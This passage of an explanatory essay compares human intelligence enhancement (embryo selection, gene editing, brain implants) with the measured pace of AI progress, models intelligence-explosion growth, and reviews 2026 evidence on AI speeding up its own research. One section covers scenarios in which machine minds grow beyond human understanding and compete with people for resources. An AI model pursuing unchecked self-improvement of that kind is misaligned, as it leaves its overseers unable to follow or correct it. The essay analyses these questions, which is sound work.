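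Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have a significant but probably not drastic impact over fifty years. But they pointed out that sperm and eggs grown from stem cells could amplify it. Scientists could then cross the highest-scoring embryos in the laboratory, select among the results and repeat, without waiting for anyone to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom put the gain from five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten at up to 65 points, again on their generous assumption about accuracy. A real score would probably also become less accurate with each round, because it would be predicting the effects of gene combinations that no living person has.

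Scientists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but nobody has done this in humans. *Iterated embryo selection* cites a forecast that the first human birth from such an egg will come in the 2030s. It also cites surveys in which 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Attitudes to IVF were similar before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, but improved greatly afterwards.

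### Why editing genes for intelligence is difficult

Selection can only use variants that the parents already carry. Gene editing could add others, with tools such as CRISPR that cut or rewrite DNA at a chosen place. Editing works best when one gene has a large, well-understood effect. In 2025, for example, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a dangerous metabolic disease by correcting one faulty gene in his liver.

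Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, nearly all with tiny effects. In 2022 Aysu Okbay and colleagues studied the DNA of about three million people and found nearly 4,000 variants linked to how long people stay in education. A typical variant was associated with less than two weeks of extra schooling. If a typical edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 15 points would take 75 successful edits.

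It is also hard to know which variants to edit. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so a variant that is correlated with high IQ may have no effect itself but sit near one that does. This doesn't matter much for embryo selection, because the chosen embryo inherits the neighbouring variant as well. But editing the first variant without its neighbour would not change IQ.

Each edit can also cut the DNA in the wrong place, delete more than intended, or change only some of an embryo's cells. If each of 75 edits had a 99% chance of doing no harm, the chance that none of them did harm would be 47%.

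An edit that works as planned can still have unwanted effects. The philosopher David Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, gives the example of mice with extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in memory. They learned faster than ordinary mice but also seemed more sensitive to pain.

Most countries with relevant rules forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found such bans in 75 countries and no country that explicitly allowed the practice. The United States has no outright ban, but since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials, which has much the same effect. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

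Commercial interest has since returned. In 2025 two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to study embryo editing. Both said they aimed to prevent inherited disease. Preventive said it had raised about $30 million.

### Benson-Tilsen's survey of stronger methods

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, has a much more ambitious goal. He wants many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above the mean, because he thinks nobody alive can work out how to make very capable AI safe in the time available. About one person in a trillion would be that able by chance. He dismisses stimulants and brain training as far too weak, and considers these alternatives:

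| Method | Main obstacles, according to Benson-Tilsen |
|---|---|
| Simulating a scanned brain on a computer | Slow processes in neurons are poorly understood; a partial success could itself become dangerous AI |
| Making a baby from a cell with many favourable variants | Setting the chemical marks on DNA that a healthy embryo needs |
| Editing genes in adult brain cells | Reaching enough cells; many of the genes matter mainly in childhood |
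| Signalling molecules that make adult brains learn like children's | Unknown side effects; some early wiring may be gone for good |
| Extra electronic wiring within a brain or between two brains | Too few connections; electrodes kill neurons |
| Transplanting lab-grown neurons | Risky surgery; the new cells may not integrate |

Benson-Tilsen favours changing the genome before birth. He writes that some genetic scores already predict more than 12% of the variation in IQ, so the correlation between score and IQ is at least a third. If scientists could make an embryo with a score ten standard deviations above the mean, its expected IQ would be at least 50 points above average (10 × ⅓ × 15).

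This calculation assumes that the effects of the variants keep adding up far outside the range anyone has observed, but they may not. A little more growth hormone makes a child taller, but a lot more causes disease. The calculation also treats the whole correlation as cause and effect, although part of it comes from families' circumstances. And nobody could use an IQ test to check whether he had reached his goal, because there are only about eight billion people to compare anyone with.

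He puts the ceiling for gene editing in adults at two or three standard deviations (30 to 45 IQ points), and calls even that optimistic. That would still be a huge gain, and it would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. But he jokes that the numbers in his summary table are made up, and his other estimates are better read as informed guesses than as forecasts.

### What brain implants can do

The most advanced brain implants restore abilities that people have lost. In a speech implant, electrodes record from the part of the brain that controls the mouth and throat, and a computer learns which patterns of activity go with which sounds. The person tries to speak, and the words appear on a screen or come out of a loudspeaker. Three trials with people who could no longer speak intelligibly had these results:

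| Trial | Words a minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 24% |
| University of California, San Francisco, 2023 | 78 | 25% |
| University of California, Davis, 2024 | About 32 | Under 3% |

People speak at about 150 words a minute in ordinary conversation. These implants are life-changing for someone with paralysis, but for a healthy person they would be slower and less reliable than speech.

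A speech implant only has to read out a sentence the brain has already composed, and engineers can check whether it got the words right. To add a new mental ability, such as greater skill at mathematics, an implant would have to send signals into the brain that improve its reasoning, and nobody knows what those signals would be. Benson-Tilsen considers this the fundamental problem with connecting brains to computers, because programmers don't know what kind of computation a brain could use.

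The closest thing to an exception is a 2018 memory study by Robert Hampson and colleagues. They recorded patterns of activity from the hippocampus while epilepsy patients successfully memorised images, then played similar patterns back through the same electrodes, and reported that the patients' recall improved by about a third. But epilepsy often damages memory, so the stimulation may have repaired a deficit, and nobody has shown that it would help a healthy brain.

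Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful about using electronics to connect distant parts of the brain, which would leave the computation to neurons. He estimates that this would take more than a million connections, while current implants have fewer than 10,000. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take nearly fifty years. Heavy investment could shorten this. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, which would be a serious problem with a million electrodes.

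### Ten bits a second

Some advocates of implants, notably Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes them, argue that people communicate with computers too slowly to keep up with AI. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech questioned this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). They estimated how much information people's behaviour conveys, in bits (one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options). A good typist produces about 120 words a minute, or ten letters a second. Because English is so predictable, each letter carries only about one bit, and the typist conveys about ten bits a second.

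Zheng and Meister found similar rates in people solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded, memorising packs of cards and playing fast computer games. The senses, by contrast, take in around a billion bits a second. If thought runs at about ten bits a second, a faster connection would carry no more information, and Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk could use a telephone instead.

Two other neuroscientists, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, replied in 2025 that the estimate is too low because it leaves out most of what the brain does to control the body. Someone who walks across rough ground while talking constantly adjusts dozens of muscles, and measuring only the words misses this. Such estimates depend on which differences in behaviour researchers count.

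A low output rate also doesn't imply little thinking. A chess player who spends twenty minutes choosing between two moves conveys one bit, but her brain has done a great deal of work. An implant that improved her thinking could be valuable even if she never communicated any faster.

The estimate is still a good reason not to expect much from a faster connection alone. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs 40 minutes to read a 10,000-word report written by an AI system. An implant that delivered the text in a second would save her little time if she still had to think through the argument to judge whether it was right.

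### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

Pearce thinks people could go through an intelligence explosion of their own. In his version of Good's loop, enhanced people use their better minds to design further enhancements, with the help of AI systems that simulate the effects of genetic changes. He expects people to merge with such systems rather than be replaced by them.

He does not think this can happen through inheritance, and concedes that genetic gains passed from parents to children would take "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years". He is right that this would be slow. At 5 points a generation and 25 years between generations, raising the average by 30 points would take 150 years. Even at the 11.5 points a generation in Shulman and Bostrom's table, it would take about 65. These gains would not speed up much as people became cleverer, because better science could improve the genetic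 scores only until they captured all the genetic variation. The gain from choosing one embryo in ten would then stay at about 11 or 12 points.

Laboratories could fit several rounds of embryo selection into one generation, but the resulting children would still have to grow up before they could improve the technique. If the first were born in 2040, they might begin serious research around 2065, and the people they helped to design would begin theirs around 2090. A company that releases a new AI model every year would release fifty between 2040 and 2090.

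Pearce's explosion therefore depends on adults who edit their own genes later this century. He calls CRISPR a "gamechanger" in the online version of his essay. He imagines "biohackers" who rewrite single genes at first and later hundreds, grow new neurons and even enlarge their skulls. An adult who became cleverer this way could start on the next improvement at once, so the cycle would no longer take a generation.

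But the cycle would still include finding out whether each change worked. Pearce acknowledges that proper trials of such changes in long-lived people would take decades, and that ethics committees would probably reject most of them. He expects biohackers to go ahead without trials, which would save time, but they would learn much less from each attempt. Someone who edits ten genes, feels sharper and does better on a test she has taken before can't tell whether the edits helped, or which ones did. She also may not discover any harm for years.

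Simulations could replace some of these trials, as Pearce hopes, if an AI system could predict how hundreds of genetic changes would affect a living brain. No existing system can do this. Developers could test and improve such a system in weeks, while the people relying on it would still be waiting to see the effects of their last set of edits.

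## Growth rates and whether a singularity is possible

Whether people can keep pace with machines depends on how fast each improves and on whether improvements in either speed up later ones. Researchers have measured both rates of improvement, but in units that can't be converted into each other.

### Measured speeds

Human IQ scores rose by about 0.28 points a year over the twentieth century, or one standard deviation every 54 years, and in several rich countries they have since stopped rising. Improvements in childhood also take a long time to affect the workforce. If schools everywhere became much better at teaching six-year-olds to reason, the first of those children would start work about 15 years later, and nearly 60 years would pass before everyone of working age had benefited.

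The best-known measure of machine progress comes from METR, which times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these horizons:

| System | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
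| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about an early 2026 update, reports that METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from seven months to about three and a half, which means roughly tenfold growth a year instead of 3.3-fold. The post predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error takes up a large part of companies' computing budgets.

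The latest figures are very uncertain. METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the system solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show the limit of its ability. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that succeeding half the time is a low standard, and that the tasks cover only software. Witkin's main complaint in *Against the METR graph* is that the tasks are unrealistic. A computer can mark all of them, none involves working with other people or AI agents, and mistakes rarely have consequences.

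The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures, including this index and METR's horizon. The speedup seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several curves fit the data well, so Epoch AI could not give an exact growth rate.

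AI companies also report how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote all their own code until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and later let AI agents edit whole files. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its AI system, Claude, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

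Anthropic also reported merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that Anthropic's researchers must have become more than twice as productive if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. On GitHub, a seventeenfold increase in code led to only 30% more releases, which is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic's code is still as good and as concise.

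### Why there is no common unit

IQ only ranks people against one another, so it can't measure a machine's progress. The time horizon uses human working time as its unit, so it depends on how fast people work as well as on what the system can do. If every programmer became twice as fast, a 12-hour task would take six hours, and Claude Opus 4.6's horizon would halve even though the system had not changed.

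Epoch AI's index has an arbitrary zero, like temperature in Celsius, so a score of 160 doesn't mean twice the capability of a score of 80. The choice of scale also affects how dramatic progress looks. The writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at an 80% success rate. A system whose horizon had grown 32-fold would have gained only about 25 points.

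*The Singularity May Never Be Near*, by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, raises the problem that Chalmers conceded, because exponential growth appears as a straight line, not an explosion, on a logarithmic scale. We therefore can't say how many times faster machines improve than people, but we can compare how much each changes over the same number of years.

### What happens during one childhood

Suppose progress slowed and the time horizon doubled only every 40 months, more than eleven times slower than the recent estimate. Over an 18-year childhood (216 months), it would double 5.4 times, growing about 42-fold. A 12-hour horizon would grow to about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work.

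At the historical rate, test scores would rise by about 5 IQ points over the same 18 years. We can't subtract one figure from the other. But if parents chose a newborn's future career from the tasks machines couldn't yet do, their list would be badly out of date by the time the child left school.

If the horizon instead kept doubling every three and a half months, the child would live through nearly 62 doublings. Machines could then complete tasks that would take a person far longer than the age of the universe, so it isn't reasonable to extend the curve that far.

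### The growth equation

Measured speeds can't show by themselves whether a singularity is possible, since growth may speed up or slow down. A simple equation separates these cases:

dI/dt = cI^k

Here, I is intelligence on a chosen scale, dI/dt is how fast it grows, c sets the basic speed, and k is how strongly existing intelligence speeds up further gains. If k is 1, a system twice as intelligent improves twice as fast. If k is 0.5, it improves about 1.4 times as fast, and if k is 2, four times as fast.

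With I starting at 1 and c at 0.1 a year, intelligence grows like this:

| Years | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 2.57 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 2.87 | Infinite |
| 20 | 4.00 | 7.39 | 9.31 | – |

When k is 1, growth is exponential, which is not always dramatic. A post by Princeton's CITP, a centre for technology policy, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest, which never makes its owner suddenly rich. When k is above 1, growth follows a curve that reaches infinity after 1/((k − 1)c) years, which is 10 years if k is 2 and 100 if k is 1.1. Nothing real becomes infinite, so in practice growth would keep speeding up until something else stopped it.

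This also limits the objection about scales, because the logarithm of a quantity heading for infinity also heads for infinity.

Intelligence can keep growing when k is below 1. In the table, it still quadruples in twenty years when k is 0.5. Machine intelligence would level off only if k fell a long way over time or it reached a ceiling.

The dispute over an intelligence explosion is therefore mostly about k. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky calls the key issue the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further intelligence a gain in intelligence can produce. Early data provide very little evidence about this. Growth leads to an explosion if k = 1.1 but not if k = 1, yet after ten years the two curves differ by only about 5%, far less than METR's margin of error.

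The equation also applies to people. If better minds produced better schools, drugs or genetic techniques, which produced still better minds, k could exceed 1. But c would probably be much smaller than for machines, because each round of improvement takes so long. If k were 2 and c were 0.01 a year instead of 0.1, the explosion would come after 100 years instead of 10. Someone who argues that people will have their own intelligence explosion has to show that the human feedback loop is quick as well as strong.

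### Chalmers, Kurzweil and the case for fast growth

Good's argument depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which is a claim about k. *Why AI may not foom*, a forum post, treats the thesis as exponential growth, with k equal to 1. But Chalmers thinks a 10% gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs that raise the next generation's intelligence by well over 10%. He gives the example of Alan Turing, whose abilities were only somewhat greater than an average person's. Turing designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important.

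Growth is faster still if clever machines also think faster. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes an argument that Yudkowsky based on the work of Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Suppose human researchers double computing speed every two years. Once AI systems take over the research, their first doubling also takes two years, but they then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. These times add up to four years, after which speed would be infinite. This is the k = 2 case of the growth equation.

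The argument relies on everything else speeding up along with the AI. A researcher who thinks a thousand times faster may design a new chip in an afternoon, but building the factory to make it still takes years.

Kurzweil reaches a similar conclusion from history. His law of accelerating returns is that progress keeps speeding up even when one kind of technology reaches its limits, because another takes over, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Hutter cites a longer record from the economist Robin Hanson, in which the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. These two accelerations make a third more believable, but they give little indication of when it might come. Hutter also warns that writers who draw such curves can choose which events to include.

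According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil has repeatedly forecast that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything any human can do, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. A billionfold increase would take about 30 doublings, or one every eight months from 2025 to 2045. In 2010 Kurzweil put the accuracy of his past predictions at 86%, though some independent estimates are much lower. His 2045 forecast is about people merged with AI, so it could come true even if people without AI don't keep pace with machines.

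### Diminishing returns and other objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad is willing to suppose that machines will reach human-level general intelligence, but doubts that they could then improve fast enough, for long enough, to far surpass people. Even at 2% growth a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. In a model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence.

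His main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people quickly catch the fish in the shallows and then take longer and longer to catch the rest. An inflation-adjusted billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving only because companies spent vastly more on research.

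Thorstad also expects bottlenecks of the kind Amdahl's law describes, because factories, mines and power stations can't all become thousands of times more efficient overnight. He notes that fast growth often ends. World population rose so quickly during the twentieth century that a 1960 model projected it would become infinite in 2026.

He has two good objections to the example of Turing. First, high returns at the very start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, are no evidence that returns stay high through many rounds. Second, intelligence is not the same as the ability to design computers. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer than he was, but they didn't invent the computer.

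Walsh expected in 2016 that machines would surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He doubted only that their intelligence would run away, for several reasons:

- Speed isn't intelligence. A dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess.
- Human-level ability may not be a special point beyond which growth takes off.
- Doing a task well differs from improving one's ability to learn. People learn new skills much more easily than they learn how to learn, and test scores took a century to rise as far as they did.
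- Each improvement may add less than the one before, so that intelligence levels off.
- Physical laws, or the complexity of intelligence itself, may set a limit.
- Some problems get harder faster than computers improve, and no ordinary computer can solve others at all.

The last two objections are the least useful to people hoping to keep pace with machines. A limit on machine intelligence helps them only if it is fairly close to human ability, and Walsh acknowledges that human ability may be far below it.

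In *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes* (2017), Adriana Braga and Robert Logan object instead that believers in the singularity reduce human intelligence to logic and computation, and so ignore curiosity, imagination, intuition, emotion, purpose, moral values, judgement and humour. If these are part of intelligence and computers can't have them, machines will never surpass human intelligence as a whole, however fast they calculate.

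### How the arguments have aged

Defenders of the intelligence explosion can accept that ideas get harder to find. Chips kept improving because companies put more and more people to work on them, and AI systems could supply extra researchers who don't need to be raised and educated. Thorstad answers that the difficulty lies in the problems, so changing the researchers can't remove it. This is true, but progress can still speed up, provided the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

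Thorstad's argument about performance is partly out of date. He observed that exponential growth in computing power had brought at best steady, linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasting, and he challenged his opponents to find any plausible measure of performance that grew exponentially. They have met that challenge with METR's time horizon. The argument isn't settled, though, because time horizon has serious limits and Epoch AI's index shows much the same progress as a fairly straight line.

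He also expected the end of Moore's law to slow AI down. So far, companies have compensated by buying more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. But this growth requires ever more money and electricity, so he may still prove right about physical limits.

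Walsh wrote that deep learning had not improved itself, and that every improvement to its algorithms had come from researchers' own intelligence. That was true in 2016 but isn't now, since AI systems write much of the code that trains their successors. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane stated in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) that no AI design had an observable capacity for autonomous self-improvement. Their claim still holds because it is limited to autonomous improvement, and people direct nearly all of the work.

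Some of Braga and Logan's list is also out of date. Language models write jokes and stories and score well on tests of emotional understanding. Whether they feel curiosity or pleasure may not affect the growth equation, because a machine that felt neither could still start an intelligence explosion if it was good enough at AI research. Judgement is harder to dismiss, because researchers have to choose which of many possible experiments are worth running. If machines stay bad at this, people will remain the slowest part of the process, which would keep k low.

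Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is not yet settled. Walsh's objections about speed, diminishing returns and ultimate limits still apply, since none of them depended on what AI could do in 2016.

### Whether AI research now speeds itself up

By late 2026 there was direct evidence about the machine loop. The economists Cunningham and colleagues describe the loop with a version of the growth equation. Better algorithms make further discoveries easier or harder to find, and they make AI systems more capable, so those systems help more with research. The sum of these two effects on future progress is k.

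Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms directly raises the rate of new discoveries by 0.3%, and also makes AI 1% more capable, which raises the rate by another 0.5% (the numbers are invented). Then k is 0.8, and progress slows unless companies add more staff or computers. If more capable AI raised the rate by 0.8% instead, k would be 1.1 and progress would speed up without extra staff or computers. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration". They point out that Good was wrong to say an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, because even fully automated research can have a k below 1.

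They roughly calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The feedback loop would therefore be about three-fifths as strong as it needs to be, but they also find signs that it has been getting stronger. In a note about the paper, METR (2026) calls the estimates very loose and a first draft.

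A k above 1 might not last. If AI sped up one part of training but not another, the slower part would soon limit the gains. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". They also distinguish narrow abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad abilities most jobs require. If only the narrow abilities accelerated, AI companies' benchmark scores would soar while the rest of the economy changed little.

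Anthropic's own estimates of how much faster its models are improving rose through the autumn. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi reports that the system card (the technical document released with a model) gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. In November, METR published an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

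METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered any multiple from 1.3 to 3 possible and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains METR's reasoning that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but doesn't account for how long it has lasted.

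*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. To protect confidential information, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before the work was published, so readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

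Employees using the best internal model gave a much higher figure. In informal polls reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR gave these estimates very little weight. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and question framing, and people are generally poor at judging how much AI speeds them up. Even if the employees were right about their own work, the whole company would not progress 12 times as fast, for the same reason that faster coding only modestly increased finished software.

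In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks AI has already doubled Anthropic's earlier pace of progress, which is the company's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

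A doubling in the speed of progress does not show that AI's effect compounds. If AI makes a company's researchers twice as productive and its contribution then stops growing, progress continues at twice the old speed indefinitely, which doubles c but leaves k unchanged. METR found that AI's contribution was growing, as we would expect if its effect compounded, but one year is too short to tell.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He calculates that on real research tasks, AI succeeds 80% of the time at work that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The OpenAI figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than in the forecasts he examined.

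Naam's figures are the better guide to what AI can do alone in an ordinary office. But they don't contradict METR's finding, because Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. An assistant that can be trusted with only fifteen minutes of work at a time can still save a researcher a lot of time if she has hundreds of such jobs. Naam also raises a different explanation for the speed-up. Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. Money buys more than training compute, so even if METR is right about compute, that doesn't fully rule out their explanation.

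A small experiment suggests that AI working alone still adds little at the frontier. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that METR estimated each further 1% took people about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The best model gained only 1% to 1.5%, while people might have gained about 4% for the same money. METR stresses that its estimate of the cost of human work is very uncertain.

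*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it soon runs out of apples, and adding a taller robot helps but adding another of the same height doesn't. The models in the speedrun started after people had already found many of the easy improvements, so the result is less informative about newer areas of research, where many easy improvements may remain.

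The 2026 evidence makes it likely that AI speeds up AI research, perhaps by a factor of two at one company, but it doesn't show that k has passed 1. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

### What people inside and outside would notice

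If k did pass 1, most people might have trouble telling. Hutter separates the participants in an explosion, whom he imagines as software minds, from the biological humans watching from outside. The humans would at first see machines thinking faster and perhaps better, and soon events would move too fast for them to follow. They might record events and study them in slow motion, but they would keep falling further behind.

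Hutter thinks outsiders would eventually stop recognising an intelligence explosion as intelligence at all. Efficient minds would compress their information to save space, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise to anyone without the key. An explosion that turned a fixed amount of matter into ever better computers would look to outsiders like an odd physical process. One that kept taking in more matter would compete with them for resources and be much harder to ignore.

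This probably overstates how little outsiders would understand, because people who couldn't follow a machine's reasoning could still see whether its medicines worked. But researchers already have a mild version of the problem, since METR has trouble measuring systems that solve nearly all its tasks.

The participants might not notice an explosion either. If every mind and its surroundings sped up by the same amount, nobody inside would feel faster, and only the outside world would seem to slow down. To a mind running a thousand times faster than ours, a one-day laboratory experiment would seem to last nearly three years. Such a mind would have a strong reason to prefer problems it could solve by thought alone, and the physical world would limit its progress on other problems.

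Like Chalmers, Hutter doubts that brain implants would let people take part in a singularity for long. If an enhanced person's intelligence exploded, the growth would happen in the artificial part, until the brain contributed almost nothing.

### How people could keep pace

Machine intelligence might plateau. Computing power could stop growing because of shortages of electricity or money, or the remaining discoveries could prove too hard for AI and people alike. But the plateau would have to come soon, while people could still do important things that machines couldn't, and it would have to last. If machines stopped improving today and the historical rise in IQ scores resumed, people would gain about 5 points over the next 18 years.

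Companies and governments could also agree to slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive and others have urged, but the slowdown would have to be drastic for people to keep up. Even if progress slowed more than elevenfold, the machines' horizon would grow 42-fold in the 18 years it takes a newborn to grow up. Limiting that growth to a single doubling would require a slowdown of about 62-fold. A more modest slowdown would still give people time to adapt to the machines.

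Unless machine progress plateaus or slows, people would need far larger gains in intelligence than anyone has yet demonstrated. Better schooling, AI tutors and embryo selection have all fallen far short. To match machines that improve every few months, a method would have to work in adults within months and then make the next improvement easier to find. It would also have to raise the abilities that still limit AI research, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing, rather than those that machines already have.

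## What a symbiosis of people, technology and information would mean

People would have less need to keep pace with machines if the two worked as parts of one system. Licklider (1960) set out an early plan for such a system in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, using the example of a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, which depends on the tree for food because its larvae live and feed inside it.

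In the partnership Licklider wanted, people would set the goals, suggest hypotheses and judge the results. The computer would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data and draw the graphs, fast enough for the person to react and try something else. Licklider did not think any existing machine and its user had this relationship. Older machines only extended a person's arm or eye, and the person supplied all the direction. At the other extreme, people in nearly automatic systems did whatever jobs engineers had failed to automate.

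His main evidence was a record of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, mostly by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he once spent several hours converting the results to the same measure, then saw what he needed to know within seconds. He was also embarrassed to find that he chose problems largely by whether the clerical work was manageable.

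By the bottleneck formula, a computer that did all this preparation instantly would have made Licklider about 6.7 times as fast (1/0.15). His record of his own work is weak evidence about scientists in general, as he admitted, but it explains why he expected so much from machines that could not yet think. Search engines and spreadsheets now do much of the preparation, and AI systems are starting to do work he reserved for people, such as suggesting hypotheses and judging results.

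This would not have surprised Licklider. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he conceded that machines would lead in the distant future. A study group on the Air Force's research problems had estimated that machines would not do much important military thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider thought this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. He expected those years to be the most creative in history.

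### Benefit and dependence

Biologists often use "symbiosis" more broadly than Licklider did. The term can cover both mutualism, in which both partners benefit, like the fig and its insect, and parasitism, in which one benefits at the other's expense, as a tapeworm does. Whether the partners can live apart is a separate matter. Aphids, for example, need bacteria called *Buchnera*, which live inside their cells and make nutrients that plant sap lacks. The bacteria have lost so many genes that they cannot survive outside the aphid.

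Dependence can also develop without much benefit. In 1966 the biologist Kwang Jeon noticed that bacteria had infected his laboratory amoebae. Many of the amoebae died, and the survivors grew poorly. Within several years their descendants were healthy again but could no longer live without the bacteria, even though they had no obvious advantage over uninfected amoebae.

People could come to depend on AI in the same way. If an office lets an AI system write all its letters for ten years, it may no longer employ anyone who can write them, even if the letters are no better than before.

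The comparison with biology is limited, because a tapeworm benefits from its host by leaving more offspring, while it is unclear whether current AI systems can benefit from anything. The nearest equivalent is that people run more copies of a system and keep developing it. A phone game that wastes someone's evenings benefits a lot by that standard, but most of the profit goes to the company that sells it, so the player's bad symbiosis may really be with other people rather than with technology.

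### How information connects people and machines

Information is the third part of the system. It passes between people and machines and changes both:

1. People write, argue and run experiments, and record the results.
2. Computers store these records, and developers train AI models on them.
3. The models transform the records into something new, such as an explanation, a program or a forecast.
4. People learn from the new material, act on it and publish some of it.
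5. People and AI systems use what is now known to build the next technology, and developers train the next models on a mixture of human and machine writing.

Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, trace a similar loop back to the first toolmakers, about 2.5 million years ago. Understanding the world better lets people change it more effectively, and the changed world then forces them to understand more. Farming, for example, allowed people to settle in one place. Their settlements needed storage, weather forecasts and waste disposal, and meeting those needs taught people how to build larger ones.

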